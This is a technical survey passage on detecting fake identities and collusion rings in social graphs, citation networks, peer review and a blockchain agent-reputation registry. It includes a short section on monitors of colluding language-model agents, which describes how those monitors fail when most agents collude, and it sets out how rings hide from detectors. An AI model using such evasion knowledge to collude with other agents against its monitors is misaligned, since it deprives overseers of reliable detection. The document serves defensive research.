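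Mixing time is the number of steps a random walk needs before its position hardly depends on where it started. In the long run, a walker on a connected graph with $m$ links is at node $v$ with probability $\deg(v)/2m$, apart from special cases in which the walk alternates forever between two sets of nodes. The mixing time is the smallest $t$ for which, from every starting point $u$,

$$\frac12\sum_v\left|P^t(u,v)-\frac{\deg(v)}{2m}\right|\le\varepsilon,$$

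where $P^t(u,v)$ is the probability of being at $v$ after $t$ steps and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. A narrow passage makes mixing slow, because the walker tends to stay on one side. Researchers call a network of $n$ nodes fast mixing if its mixing time grows only in proportion to $\log n$. The methods need an honest region that mixes faster than the whole graph does.

### SybilGuard: routes that have to cross an attack edge

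The first of these methods, *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006), lets each participant decide whom to accept without seeing the whole graph. Each link is meant to represent strong trust between two people, who exchange a secret key by phone or in some other way outside the system. A person fooled by an adversary would share one key with that adversary, creating one attack edge however many fake identities the adversary had.

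Each participant sends out routes of $w$ steps, and a verifier accepts a stranger if enough of their routes meet. The routes are random walks, except that every node has a fixed table that matches each incoming link with a different outgoing link. Two routes that enter a node by the same link therefore follow the same path from then on. Fake identities can reach the honest region only over attack edges, so all their routes that cross the same attack edge merge. The tables also ensure that at most $w$ different routes can arrive at a meeting point by the same link, one for each possible number of steps. With $g$ attack edges, a verifier whose own routes mostly stay in the honest region accepts at most $gw$ fakes.

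In a simulated network of a million nodes, honest routes needed about 1,900 steps to meet reliably. With 2,500 attack edges, 99.8% of honest nodes still had most of their routes entirely in the honest region. But for those nodes, the guarantee only limits accepted fakes to about $2{,}500 \times 1{,}900$, or 4.8 million, which is almost five per honest node. The guarantee is therefore useful only when there are far fewer attack edges.

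### SybilRank: a short walk from the seeds

SybilRank lowers the number of fakes per attack edge to about $\log n$. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), designed it for a company that can see its entire social graph. The company divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds. In each round, every node shares all its trust equally among its neighbours and collects what they send:

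$$T^{(i)}(v)=\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\frac{T^{(i-1)}(u)}{\deg(u)}.$$

SybilRank stops after about $\log n$ rounds, divides each node's trust by its degree, and ranks the nodes by the result, with the most suspicious at the bottom.

If the calculation continued, each node's trust would become proportional to its degree, and dividing by degree would give every node the same score. SybilRank therefore must stop after trust has spread through the honest region but before much of it has crossed the attack edges. The example network has seven agents, and $\log_2 7$ is about 2.8, so three or four rounds are appropriate. The table starts with 26 units of trust at S, which makes the long-run score 1.

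| Agent | Degree | Score after three rounds | Score after four rounds | Long-run score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 1.08 | 2.55 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 2.57 | 1.31 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2.53 | 1.49 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0.81 | 2.05 | 1 |
| X | 5 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Y and Z, each | 4 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 |

In both columns, every honest agent ranks above the whole ring, whereas EigenTrust ranked X first after the same mistake. This is partly because links here work in both directions, so X sends a fifth of its trust back to C each round. Under EigenTrust, trust left the ring only by returning to the seed. SybilRank still depends entirely on its seed. If the 26 units start at X instead, X, Y and Z rank above all the honest agents after four rounds.

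The limit per attack edge follows from how much trust an edge can carry. If trust has spread evenly, with about $q$ units per link at each honest node, an attack edge carries about $q$ units into the fake region each round, or $q\log n$ in total. A fake with even one link needs at least $q$ units to score as well as an honest node, so one attack edge can raise only about $\log n$ fakes to that level. Cao and colleagues prove that the number of fakes ranked above honest nodes grows no faster than $g\log n$, provided that the honest region is fast mixing and the attack edges are placed at random. For a million nodes, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, compared with SybilGuard's 1,900 fakes per attack edge, although the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified.

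The random placement matters because trust is concentrated near the seeds in the early rounds, so an attack edge near a seed carries more than $q$. SybilRank became less accurate when simulated attackers placed their links close to a seed, but its accuracy was more stable than that of the five other methods compared.

Extra endorsements inside a ring do not help it, because they raise its members' degrees without bringing in trust. In a simulation with 10,000 Facebook users and 5,000 fakes, Cao and colleagues increased each fake's links to other fakes from 4 to 40, which made SybilRank more accurate and EigenTrust less accurate. Attack edges did more damage. With 1,500 of them, a random honest user ranked above a random fake only 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

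### Honest communities that look fake

Two groups of honest people may also have few links between them. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared SybilGuard with three similar methods on an artificial network of two honest communities, each with 256 nodes. All four methods ranked the seed's own community first but agreed on little else. An ordinary community-finding algorithm, not designed to catch fakes, detected them about as well as the specialised methods did. The specialised methods were in effect finding the community around the seed and treating everyone outside it as suspicious.

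The researchers then used 40 randomly placed links to attach 256 fakes to an honest network of 512 nodes. They rewired the honest part in stages until only five links joined its two halves, and the accuracy of all four methods fell almost to chance. This happened because about 20 of the 40 links would reach the seed's half, so the fakes had more links to it than the other honest half did. Across eight real networks, accuracy also fell as community structure grew stronger, with a correlation of −0.81.

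Attackers can exploit this weakness by choosing whom to befriend. In a network of graduate students on Facebook, simulated fake accounts that placed their links close enough to the seed ranked above honest users.

Cao and colleagues handled multiple communities by first finding them with a separate algorithm, then putting seeds in each one. SybilRank can use many seeds without extra computation. People have to check the proposed seeds, but the number of checks can be small.

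### The deployment at Tuenti

Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, gave Cao and colleagues a snapshot of its friendship graph from August 2011, with 11.3 million users and 1.4 billion links. The company employed 14 people to review accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. The researchers found 25 communities with more than 100,000 users each and checked about 100 accounts as possible seeds, four for each community. They also removed links from users with extremely many friends and excluded very new users from the ranking, since both could cause errors.

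The team inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all were fake. It then sampled 100 accounts from each successive group of 50,000. Every account sampled from the lowest 50,000 was fake, as were about 90% of accounts in the lowest 200,000. Above that point, the proportion of fakes fell quickly to about 50% and then 10%. Cao and colleagues estimated that staff could find 180,000 fakes in about 570 hours by checking the lowest 200,000 accounts, compared with 10,300 hours if they relied on user reports.

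This is good evidence that SybilRank can find many fakes in a real network, but not that it finds most of them. The researchers withheld their estimate of how many fakes the whole network contained, citing confidentiality, and acknowledged that a fake with many real friends can rank high. They applied no competing graph method at Tuenti, so the comparison there is only with user reports.

### Fake accounts on Renren

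Fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, had a very different structure. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied about 660,000 that the company had banned. Roughly 80% had no link to another fake (the paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 70%). The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 links to real users. Each fake therefore had about 155 real friends on average. By the formula above, the group's conductance was

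$$\frac{9{,}848{,}881}{2\times134{,}941+9{,}848{,}881}\approx0.97,$$

compared with 1/13 for the ring in the example. Every other connected group of fakes also had more links to real users than among its own members.

Even the links between fakes were mostly accidental. Commercial programs sent friend requests to popular users, who were more likely to accept strangers, and some fakes had become popular enough to receive requests from other fakes.

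Cao and colleagues replied that their method does not require fakes to link to each other, only to have few links to real users. They also pointed out that Tuenti was invitation-only, so a fake there had at least one link, to whoever invited it. The first point is correct, but it does not make the method work on Renren, where there were many attack edges.

Renren's fakes could instead be identified by how they made friends. Real users accepted only 26% of friend requests from fakes, compared with 79% of requests from other real users. One detector combined this acceptance rate with the frequency of requests and the number of links among an account's friends. In a test on 2,000 accounts, it caught nearly 99% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of real users.

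Later methods combined such behaviour with the graph. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which uses a new Facebook account's choice of whom to send friend requests to and how those people respond. It detected new fakes accurately after only a few requests.

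### Defending only a neighbourhood

Alvisi and colleagues calculated how many attack edges, or links between honest users and fakes, an adversary needs to escape notice. They let the adversary copy an entire honest network and propose as many links between the two networks as the original contained. Honest users accepted each proposal with a fixed probability. On a Facebook network of 63,392 users, the estimated conductance, which is low when few links join two regions, was 0.020 before the attack. It dropped to 0.005 when users accepted 1% of proposals, which made the attack visible. When they accepted 10%, it was 0.020 again, although the adversary had only about 1.3 attack edges per fake. Users of the social network Renren accepted 26% of requests from fakes, well above the 10% that hid this attack.

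The authors therefore recommend that an honest participant ask for a list of, say, the hundred identities it has most reason to trust, instead of trying to classify everyone. They propose building this list with personalised PageRank, and argue that the premises are more likely to hold inside one close community than across a whole network. The amount of computation also depends on the length of the list, not the size of the network. Such a list is often enough, since someone looking for a translation agent, for example, may need only a few trustworthy candidates.

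The narrower goal leaves honest outsiders unclassified, which is better than labelling them fake. Attack edges near the seed are still a danger, because a successful deception there can put a fake on the list. Alvisi and colleagues also found that even sophisticated graph methods failed against the crude attacks seen on Renren unless simple checks of other properties came first.

### Endorsements written by programs

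Two of the four premises clearly hold for agents. An owner can have a program write all the endorsements inside a ring for little more than transaction fees. Most clients can also name at least one agent they trust, such as one they run themselves.

Attack edges are much less certain to be scarce. An agent programmed to rate every completed job will endorse X after one good translation, and X is paid for the job. Yu and colleagues relied on people who knew each other well and would accept only a limited number of friends. An agent may deal with thousands of strangers, and none of those dealings requires a friendship.

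In a friendship graph, a fake cannot create an attack edge alone, but in a registry X can endorse A without A's consent. This lets the ring hide if the analyst ignores the direction of endorsements. Suppose X, Y and Z each endorse S, A, B and C. These twelve new links raise the ring's conductance from 1/13 to 13/25, although no honest agent has made another mistake. Counting only mutual endorsements would prevent this, but S and B have none, so the seed would be cut off. Registries also do not record refused endorsements, so they lack the signal that exposed fakes on Renren.

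The honest region may be poorly connected too. Registered agents seldom rate each other, so a walk along endorsements between them would soon reach a dead end. Adding clients' wallets to the graph would connect more agents, since one client may have rated several. But an adversary's wallet could then link X to A by rating both.

The evidence from Tuenti, Renren and Facebook concerns friendships between people, so it can't establish how often honest agents endorse fake ones. AgentValve's test on Ethereum transactions is closer to the agent setting, but it fixed the capacity of the attack edges, so their scarcity was assumed rather than tested. A useful test would let adversaries do real jobs for honest agents and measure how many endorsements they earned and what resources that took.

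## Detecting rings by reciprocity, density and shared endorsers

SybilGuard and SybilRank need a trusted seed and work only if there are few links between honest and fake agents. Other detectors require neither. They examine how the members of a group endorse each other or the same targets, and flag patterns that honest agents seldom produce. They cannot find fakes that do not form such groups, which included most of the fakes on Renren.

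### Four measures of a suspicious group

Reciprocal pairs, cycles and cliques each lie inside one strongly connected component, so a search for rings can start with those components. Tarjan's algorithm finds them all in a single pass. It follows arrows as far as they lead, numbers each agent on arrival and puts it on a stack. For each agent, it records the lowest number on the stack that a route from that agent leads back to. If this is the agent's own number, the agent and every agent above it on the stack form a component.

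In the example network, a search from S could number the agents S, A, B, C, X, Y, Z from 1 to 7. C's endorsement of A leads back to number 2, so C belongs in the same component as A. No arrow from X, Y or Z leads to a number lower than X's, which is 5, so the algorithm takes those three off the stack as a component. Then it takes off A, B and C, and finally S alone. The algorithm handles each agent and arrow once, so the running time is proportional to $|V| + |E|$. The honest trio is also a component, so the result only shows where to look more closely.

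Reciprocity is the share of endorsements within a group that the endorsed agent returns. Among S, A, B and C it is 2 of 6, because only A and C endorse each other. Among X, Y and Z it is 6 of 6. The calculation takes one lookup per endorsement. In a clique, every possible endorsement exists, so reciprocity is always 100% and an analyst who has already identified the clique learns nothing more from it.

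Shared endorsers can expose agents that buy praise from the same source. If $N(u)$ is the set of agents that endorse $u$, the Jaccard overlap of two agents is

$$J(u,v)=\frac{|N(u)\cap N(v)|}{|N(u)\cup N(v)|}.$$

Of the three agents that endorse Y or Z, only X endorses both, so the overlap between Y and Z is 1/3. A and B also have an overlap of 1/3, because they share S. The measure works poorly on small cliques because agents do not endorse themselves. In a clique of $n$ agents, any two members share $n-2$ endorsers out of $n$, so their overlap is 1/3 in a clique of three but 0.8 in a clique of ten.

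A registry of 170,000 agents has about 14 billion pairs to compare. A program can skip pairs without a common endorser, but a single client that has rated 10,000 agents still leaves about 50 million pairs to compare.

The fourth measure is density, defined here as the number of edges per agent. Peeling is a fast way to find a dense group. It repeatedly removes the agent with the fewest edges and returns the densest group left at any stage. The example network has 13 edges, counting C's mistake.

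| Agent removed | Agents left | Edges left | Edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 13 | 1.86 |
| S | 6 | 11 | 1.83 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 1.80 |
| A | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 2.00 |
| X | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

Peeling therefore returns X, Y and Z. It takes time proportional to $|E|\log|V|$ with a suitable data structure, and the group it returns is at least half as dense as the densest group in the graph.

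Each measure misses some kinds of ring, as four arrangements of ten identities show.

| Arrangement | Largest component | Reciprocity | Highest endorser overlap | Edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way cycle | 10 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Clique | 10 | 100% | 0.8 | 9 |
| Nine raters, one target | 1 | 0% | No pair to compare | 0.9 |
| Five raters, the same five targets | 1 | 0% | 1 | 2.5 |

The star with a single target is the hardest to detect, and campaigns in ERC-8004's registry resemble it. The star's density stays below 1 however many raters join, because each rater adds one node and one edge.

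### Expected links and citation cartels

Peeling only narrowly succeeded in the example. If B also endorsed A and C also endorsed B, peeling would return A, B, C, X, Y and Z, at 2.17 edges per node, although the ring had not changed. Edges per node also favours large groups. A clique of ten has 9 edges per node, fewer than the 9.9 in an honest community of 100 agents who each endorse a tenth of the others. The fraction of possible edges favours small groups instead, since every reciprocal pair scores 100%.

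A null model avoids these problems by predicting how many links two parties would have without any special arrangement. The simplest kind uses only the number of links each party gives and receives. Suppose one journal gives 1,000 citations and another receives 500, in a network with 2 million citations. If citations fell at random, the expected number from the first to the second would be $1{,}000 \times 500 / 2{,}000{,}000 = 0.25$. Eight citations would be 32 times the expected number, but if both journals are about lasers, they have a good reason to cite each other more often than chance predicts.

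Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, took account of this in a search for citation cartels, groups of journals that cite each other to raise their impact factors. Their algorithm, CIDRE, sorts the journals into blocks that roughly match research fields. For a journal $i$ in block $a$ and a journal $j$ in block $b$, it then predicts the number of citations from $i$ to $j$ as

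$$e_{ij}=C_{ab}\times\frac{o_i}{O_a}\times\frac{r_j}{R_b}.$$

Here $C_{ab}$ is the number of citations from block $a$ to block $b$. The first fraction is $i$'s share of the citations its block gives, and the second is $j$'s share of the citations its block receives. If the laser journals give 50,000 citations and receive 40,000, including 20,000 between laser journals, the prediction rises from 0.25 to 5, so eight citations are unremarkable.

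CIDRE keeps an arrow only if it carries significantly more citations than predicted and more than half of them go to papers from the previous two years, the period that counts towards the impact factor. For each journal, it then calculates the share of outgoing citations that are excessive and go to the rest of the group (the donor score), and the share of incoming citations that are excessive and come from the rest of the group (the recipient score). It repeatedly removes journals with both scores below 15%, then flags as suspicious any remaining connected group with at least 50 citations between its members.

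Kojaku and colleagues compared the results with suspensions by Journal Citation Reports, the service that publishes impact factors. It had suspended 46 pairs of journals for excessive citations between them, which the researchers merged into 22 groups. CIDRE matched 12 of the 22 at least once, often before the suspension. Three standard community-finding algorithms matched none, even when two of them were restricted to very small communities. Some misses were due to gaps in the data. CIDRE missed one group because the database left out two retracted papers, and found it after the researchers added them.

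CIDRE also found 159 groups that the service had not suspended, and many have innocent explanations. The *Keats Shelley Journal* published an annual bibliography with 40 pages of references, and those references supplied at least 57% of the impact factors of seven other journals. Two crystallography journals required authors who used a certain program to cite the paper describing it. Kojaku and colleagues therefore warn against using CIDRE for automated decisions.

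The null model's predictions for a block always add up to the number of citations the block contains, so a ring that made up an entire block would show no excess in total. This weakness might affect an agent registry with many small, isolated rings.

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, reran CIDRE on open citation data. It found none of the 15 pairs of journals that Clarivate, the owner of Journal Citation Reports, had named for the years 2018 to 2023. The open data lacked some journals' reference lists, but CIDRE also missed two pairs with good data. In one of them, the large journal *Optik* supplied 83% of the citations that the much smaller *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* received, but these were only 5.7% of the citations *Optik* gave. CIDRE therefore removed *Optik*, which left the small journal without a partner. Lowering the threshold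 for donors did not help, because large journals then linked unrelated groups, and the largest group grew from 28 journals to as many as 3,056. Similarly, an agent that has rated thousands of others could support one small affiliate with a few dozen ratings and escape this kind of detector.

Mohasel Arjomandi then ignored the groups and flagged any journal that received at least 50 excessive citations, if these made up at least 15% of its total. The table compares this test with two simpler ones on 28 journals that Clarivate had listed for this practice.

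| Test | Listed journals flagged | All journals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Null model with fields | 10 of 28 | 3.4% |
| Null model without fields | 14 of 28 | 11.6% |
| At least 15% and 50 citations from one donor, no null model | 7 of 28 | 3.0% |

Without fields, the null model caught four more listed journals but flagged more than three times as many journals overall. The plain rule did almost as well as the null model with fields, and with only 28 cases the difference could be due to chance. The test had flagged one of the six journals that Clarivate newly listed for 2024 and 2025, which is too few to show that it can predict new cases.

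### FRAUDAR and camouflage

The owner of a ring can try to hide it by having its members also endorse popular honest agents. Twitter accounts that sell their follows similarly follow celebrities as well. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) calls such links camouflage and presents a version of peeling that resists it.

FRAUDAR separates users from the targets they follow or review, and gives less weight to links to popular targets. For a group $R$ of users and targets, it calculates

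$$g(R)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E_R}\frac{1}{\log(d_v+5)},$$

where $E_R$ contains the links inside the group and $d_v$ is the number of users linked to target $v$. A link to a target with ten followers counts about five times as much as a link to one with a million. This keeps celebrities and their many honest followers from looking like the most suspicious group.

Camouflage can't lower the ring's score, because it adds links only from fake users to honest targets. It doesn't change the number of links inside the ring or the popularity of the ring's own targets. If the weights depended on how many links each user had made, fake users could lower the ring's score by following more celebrities.

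The guarantee for peeling also limits how much fraud can remain hidden, since no group can score more than twice as high as the group FRAUDAR returns. On a set of TripAdvisor reviews, a ring with 50 fake users and between 100 and 1,000 targets could avoid detection only if it contained fewer than 2% of its possible links. This calculation assumes that at least half of each target's reviews are fake.

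In tests on Amazon reviews, Hooi and colleagues added 200 fake users and 200 fake products to a network with 2,000 of each. When the density of reviews between fake users and fake products was at least 4%, FRAUDAR identified the fake users with an F1 above 0.95, with or without camouflage. A competing method reached 0.9 only at densities above 6% and without camouflage.

The researchers also ran FRAUDAR on a 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible follows present. Reviewers who did not know which accounts were flagged then inspected a sample from the block and two comparison groups. They classed 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts of similar popularity.

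FRAUDAR clearly found an unusual block of accounts, but many of them showed no other sign of fraud. Tweets showed the use of follower-buying services for 41% of the followers and 26% of the followed accounts. Leaving out deleted, protected and suspended accounts raises these figures to 62% and 42%, so the abstract's claim that a majority of the accounts had such tweets is true only of the remaining followers.

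A ring can also make its fake users act less alike. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) describes a campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, in which 3 million fake accounts followed only 20 targets. About 3 in a million of the possible links among these accounts existed, which is close to the density for legitimate users. The paper argues that FRAUDAR is vulnerable when fraudsters spread their links this way.

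### Small rings in peer review

FRAUDAR's successes involved hundreds or thousands of fake accounts. Jecmen and colleagues tested whether similar methods could find a much smaller ring from reviewers' bids on conference papers. They used bids from the 2021 conference on autonomous agents, with 596 reviewers, and a partly artificial dataset with 2,483. In each trial, they chose some reviewers at random to form the ring and added bids between them until it reached a target density. They repeated each setting 50 times without giving the detectors the ring's size.

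When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best detector across both datasets returned a group whose Jaccard overlap with the real ring averaged 31%. A detector would score about the same by naming all ten colluders and 22 honest reviewers. Plain peeling looks for the group with the most edges per node, but even when the researchers computed that group exactly, it was consistently far too large to be a good guide. TellTail, which compares each group with a randomly rewired network, was better at finding larger rings. FRAUDAR worked well on the conference data with at least 20 colluders and dense bidding, but failed completely with 14 colluders who bid on everything.

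On the conference data, the detectors also missed rings of eight to twelve colluders with every possible arrow between them. No honest group of that size had this pattern, so similarity to honest groups does not explain all of these failures. An algorithm that does not know the ring's size must also compare it with larger, looser groups, and may select one of those instead.

Undetected colluders got a fellow ring member assigned to up to 30% of their papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. Up to 54% and 35% of these colluders, respectively, had at least one paper reviewed by another member.

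Jecmen and colleagues used only bids and authorship, so they did not show that detection is impossible. Data on past co-authorship, or on the similarity between a reviewer's work and a paper, might make detection easier. But real colluders often work in the same field, so they may be harder to spot than a random group. Small rings are also a serious concern for agent registries, because three identities that endorse one another already match the average number of ratings per rated agent on Ethereum.

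### Detectors built for agents

Several recent detectors use machine learning to find harmful agents in teams of language models. *G-Safeguard* (2025) estimates how likely each agent is to be under attack by training a graph neural network, which classifies each node partly from information about its neighbours. *SentinelAgent* (2025) uses a language model to monitor a graph of the team's actions, and its abstract lists collusion among the threats it can identify. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) converts agents' messages to numbers, averages them, and flags any agent whose messages are far from the average.

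All three analyze what agents do or say inside a team. The team's operator can record this, but a registry of ratings doesn't contain it. Comparing each agent with the average is also risky if most agents are colluding, because their messages then largely determine the average.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a registry where agents endorse one another, which the Zurich company MolTrust opened in March 2026. The system links two agents if the Jaccard overlap of their endorsers is at least 0.8, and treats each connected group as a cluster. It also penalises any non-seed agent whose endorsements come from fewer than three fields (shopping and travel, for example).

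By the formula above, a clique would need at least ten members to reach the 0.8 threshold, so the test would miss X, Y and Z. Larger rings can stay below the threshold by adding a few identities. For example, if ten fake agents endorse the same two targets, the targets have an overlap of 1. If each target also gets two endorsers of its own, the overlap falls to $10/14$, or 0.71. The diversity rule forces a ring to work in several fields, but it also penalises an honest translator whose customers all come from one field.

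Kroehl acknowledges that these thresholds are rules of thumb and have not been tested under attack. The registry has only dozens of agents, so there is little evidence yet of how often they would miss a ring or flag an honest group.

MolTrust also folds the result back into a single score. According to MolTrust's description of the formula, an agent gets 60% of its direct endorsement score, 30% of its endorsers' average score, and small bonuses for working in several fields and for proven interactions. The system then subtracts 20 points for each violation that the cluster detector finds. Suppose a ring member has direct and endorser scores of 95, credentials in three fields and five proven interactions. Its score is

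$$0.6\times95+0.3\times95+0.1\times30+10-20=78.5,$$

which earns a B, or "good standing". An honest specialist with direct and endorser scores of 80, one field and no proven interactions gets 73, even before any penalty for lack of diversity. MolTrust's software does return the penalty as a separate item, so a client can check for it. But a client that only requires a score of 75 would hire the ring member and turn the specialist away.

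## Common ownership behind separate identities: evidence from a public agent registry

Throwaway wallets that praise the same agent may share a source of money, even if the endorsement graph shows nothing else in common between them. A new blockchain wallet is empty, so it cannot submit a rating until someone sends it enough of the blockchain's own currency to pay the transaction fee. The ledger permanently records that first payment. An analyst can overlay a graph of these payments on the endorsement graph to check whether endorsers that look separate got their first funds from the same place.

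### Counting funders instead of endorsers

Let $r(u)$ be the account at the end of the trail when an analyst follows first payments back from identity $u$. Instead of counting all the endorsers of agent $v$, the analyst can count the different sources of funds behind them, leaving out $v$'s own source:

$$k(v)=\left|\{\,r(u) : (u,v)\in E,\ r(u)\neq r(v)\,\}\right|.$$

Suppose one account first funded X, Y and Z in the example network, while S, A, B and C each had a separate source. After C's mistake, X has three endorsements by a plain count, more than any honest agent. By the new count, A, B and C have two each, X has one, and Y and Z have none.

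Suppose that S, A, B and C all withdrew their first funds from the same exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for its customers. They would look like a single party, so A, B and C would each drop to zero. X would keep its one endorsement from C and rank first. The method therefore works only if a shared source of funds usually means a shared owner.

Analysts first used funding patterns of this kind to protect airdrops, which are giveaways of new tokens to a service's early users. Some people open many accounts to collect more than their share. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) describes two ways they fund these accounts. In the radial pattern, one main account pays all the others directly, and in the sequential pattern, each account passes the money on to the next. The owner usually collects whatever is left at the end. Liu and Zhu look for regular transfers as well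 as similar activity, because unconnected users who followed the same online tutorial could also behave alike.

### Grouping reviewers by first funder

ERC-8004 bans owners from rating their own agents. An owner who gets around the ban by using a new wallet has to fund that wallet first. Xiong and colleagues used this funding to look for such wallets among all those that had submitted feedback on Ethereum, BSC and Base up to 13 May 2026.

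For each reviewer, the researchers found the account that first sent it the blockchain's own currency. If A first funded B and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group, with A at its root. They counted an address that appeared on two blockchains as one reviewer, and they put reviewers in the same group if one account first funded them on different blockchains, such as Ethereum and Base. They left out funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) because they regarded these as infrastructure. They then flagged the reviewers in these groups as Sybil identities and recalculated every agent's score without the flagged feedback.

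For an agent with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the effect on its score is

$$\Delta_a = S_a - S_a^{(-\text{flagged})},$$

so a positive number means that the flagged reviewers had raised the score.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
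| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with only flagged feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Agents with both kinds of feedback | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
| Median effect on their scores | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |
| Mean effect on their scores | +10.9 | −11.5 | −5.2 |

On BSC, about 45 reviewers wrote almost all the feedback. On Ethereum, most reviewers were flagged, but they averaged fewer than three ratings each, compared with about eleven for the others. Removing the flagged feedback therefore leaves most rated agents on BSC and Base with no feedback, but only about a sixth of those on Ethereum.

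An agent can lose all its feedback in this way without having cheated. For example, an agent with one customer would lose its only rating if that customer happened to share a funder with another reviewer.

The changes in score are also hard to interpret, because the average combines ratings on different scales. On Base, for example, 957 ratings with the tag "miner-vouch" all had a value of 1, which apparently meant "yes". When averaged with ratings out of 100, a "yes" counts as a very low rating. The negative effects on BSC and Base are therefore not evidence that anyone was trying to damage the agents.

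The increase on Ethereum looks more like promotion. It was largest among agents with a valid registration file and a declared service, the ones a customer could most easily hire. Of the 253 such agents with ratings, 81% had some flagged feedback. Among the 144 that also had unflagged feedback, the median effect was +15.9. Xiong and colleagues infer that attackers chose the agents most likely to attract customers. The number of reviews may explain the 81%, since an agent with many reviews is more likely to have at least one from a flagged reviewer, but it would not explain why the flagged reviews were so much more favourable.

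On Base, flagged reviewers rated agents of every kind. About 41% of the rated agents had no link to a registration file, and 98.5% of those agents had flagged feedback. Customers would have had trouble finding out what these agents offered, so many of their ratings probably came from programs that worked through a list of agents.

### Three measures of how a group rates

Xiong and colleagues use three measures to describe what a group did with its wallets, since shared funding does not show this. For a group $g$, let $N_g$ be the number of ratings it submitted, $A_g$ the number of different agents it rated, and $P_g$ the set of reviewer–agent pairs with at least one rating.

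Fan-out is the number of agents per rating:

$$\text{Fan-out}(g)=\frac{A_g}{N_g}.$$

It is 1 if every rating goes to a different agent and close to 0 if many ratings go to a few agents.

The repeated-feedback share is the proportion of ratings that go beyond a reviewer's first rating of an agent:

$$RS(g)=1-\frac{|P_g|}{N_g}.$$

If ten reviewers each rate one agent once, this share is 0. If one reviewer rates an agent ten times, it is 0.9.

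The effective number of templates measures how varied the ratings are. If $p(x)$ is the proportion of the group's ratings that use template $x$, then

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x), \qquad D=2^{H}.$$

$D$ is 4 for a group that uses four templates equally often, but only about 1.4 for a group that uses one template for 90% of its ratings and another for the rest. The researchers calculated $D$ separately for the scores and for the pairs of tags that name what each score measures.

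In one group on Ethereum, nine reviewers submitted 90 ratings of three agents. The group's fan-out was $3/90 \approx 0.033$ and its repeated-feedback share was 0.70. That share corresponds to 27 distinct reviewer–agent pairs, the most that nine reviewers and three agents can form, so every reviewer rated all three agents, on average more than three times each. The effective number of scores was 1.7, and 89% of the ratings were 100. But the effective number of tag pairs was 17.9, so a detector based only on repeated tags would have missed this group.

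A much larger group on BSC had 20 reviewers, whose wallets shared a single funder. They submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about 74% of all the BSC feedback in the study. The repeated-feedback share was 0.873, meaning that reviewers rated each agent they reviewed about eight times on average. On its busiest day, the group submitted 6,295 ratings, more than four a minute, so a program almost certainly wrote them.

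The purpose of the BSC group is less clear. About 73% of its scores were 70, an odd choice for anyone trying to promote an agent, and its most common tag was "personality". It might have been running an automated test of chatbots. Even so, if one owner controls all 20 wallets, a customer who counted them as 20 independent opinions would be misled.

### Eighty wallets on Base

The clearest case of common control is on Base, where a single operator used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewer wallets. Each wallet rated ten agents, all at 100, for a total of 800 ratings. At the median fee on Base, submitting them would have cost about $2.16.

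The wallets also behaved alike before and after the ratings. A blockchain numbers each account's transactions in order, so an analyst can compare two accounts' histories step by step. Of the 80 wallets, 56 made only eight transactions, followed by ten ratings in a row, and then nothing more. In all, 79 wallets made no transactions after their ratings. Eighty real customers would have been very unlikely to do this by chance, even if they had all used the same exchange.

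The repeated-feedback share is 0 because no wallet rated the same agent twice, and the effective number of scores is 1 because every score was 100. The fan-out depends on whether all the wallets rated the same ten agents, which Xiong and colleagues do not report. If they did, each agent received 80 perfect ratings and the fan-out is $10/800 = 0.0125$. If no two wallets rated the same agent, 800 agents received one perfect rating each and the fan-out is 1. The number of agents was probably well above ten, because the researchers call the case a "queue sweep", their term for a group that moves across many agents and seldom returns to one.

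The example also shows why fan-out is hard to interpret alone. If the Base wallets did rate the same ten agents, their fan-out would be slightly lower than the BSC group's 0.014, even though only the BSC reviewers rated the same agents repeatedly. Fan-out falls whenever more reviewers rate the same agents, so an agent with many honest customers can also have a low value.

Common control of the 80 wallets does not establish that the owners of the rated agents were involved. An owner may have paid for the ratings, or the operator might have been building a record of activity on the registry so that the wallets would qualify for an airdrop. If the aim was an airdrop, the choice of agents would hardly matter, and their owners might not have known about the ratings.

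### What a shared funder shows

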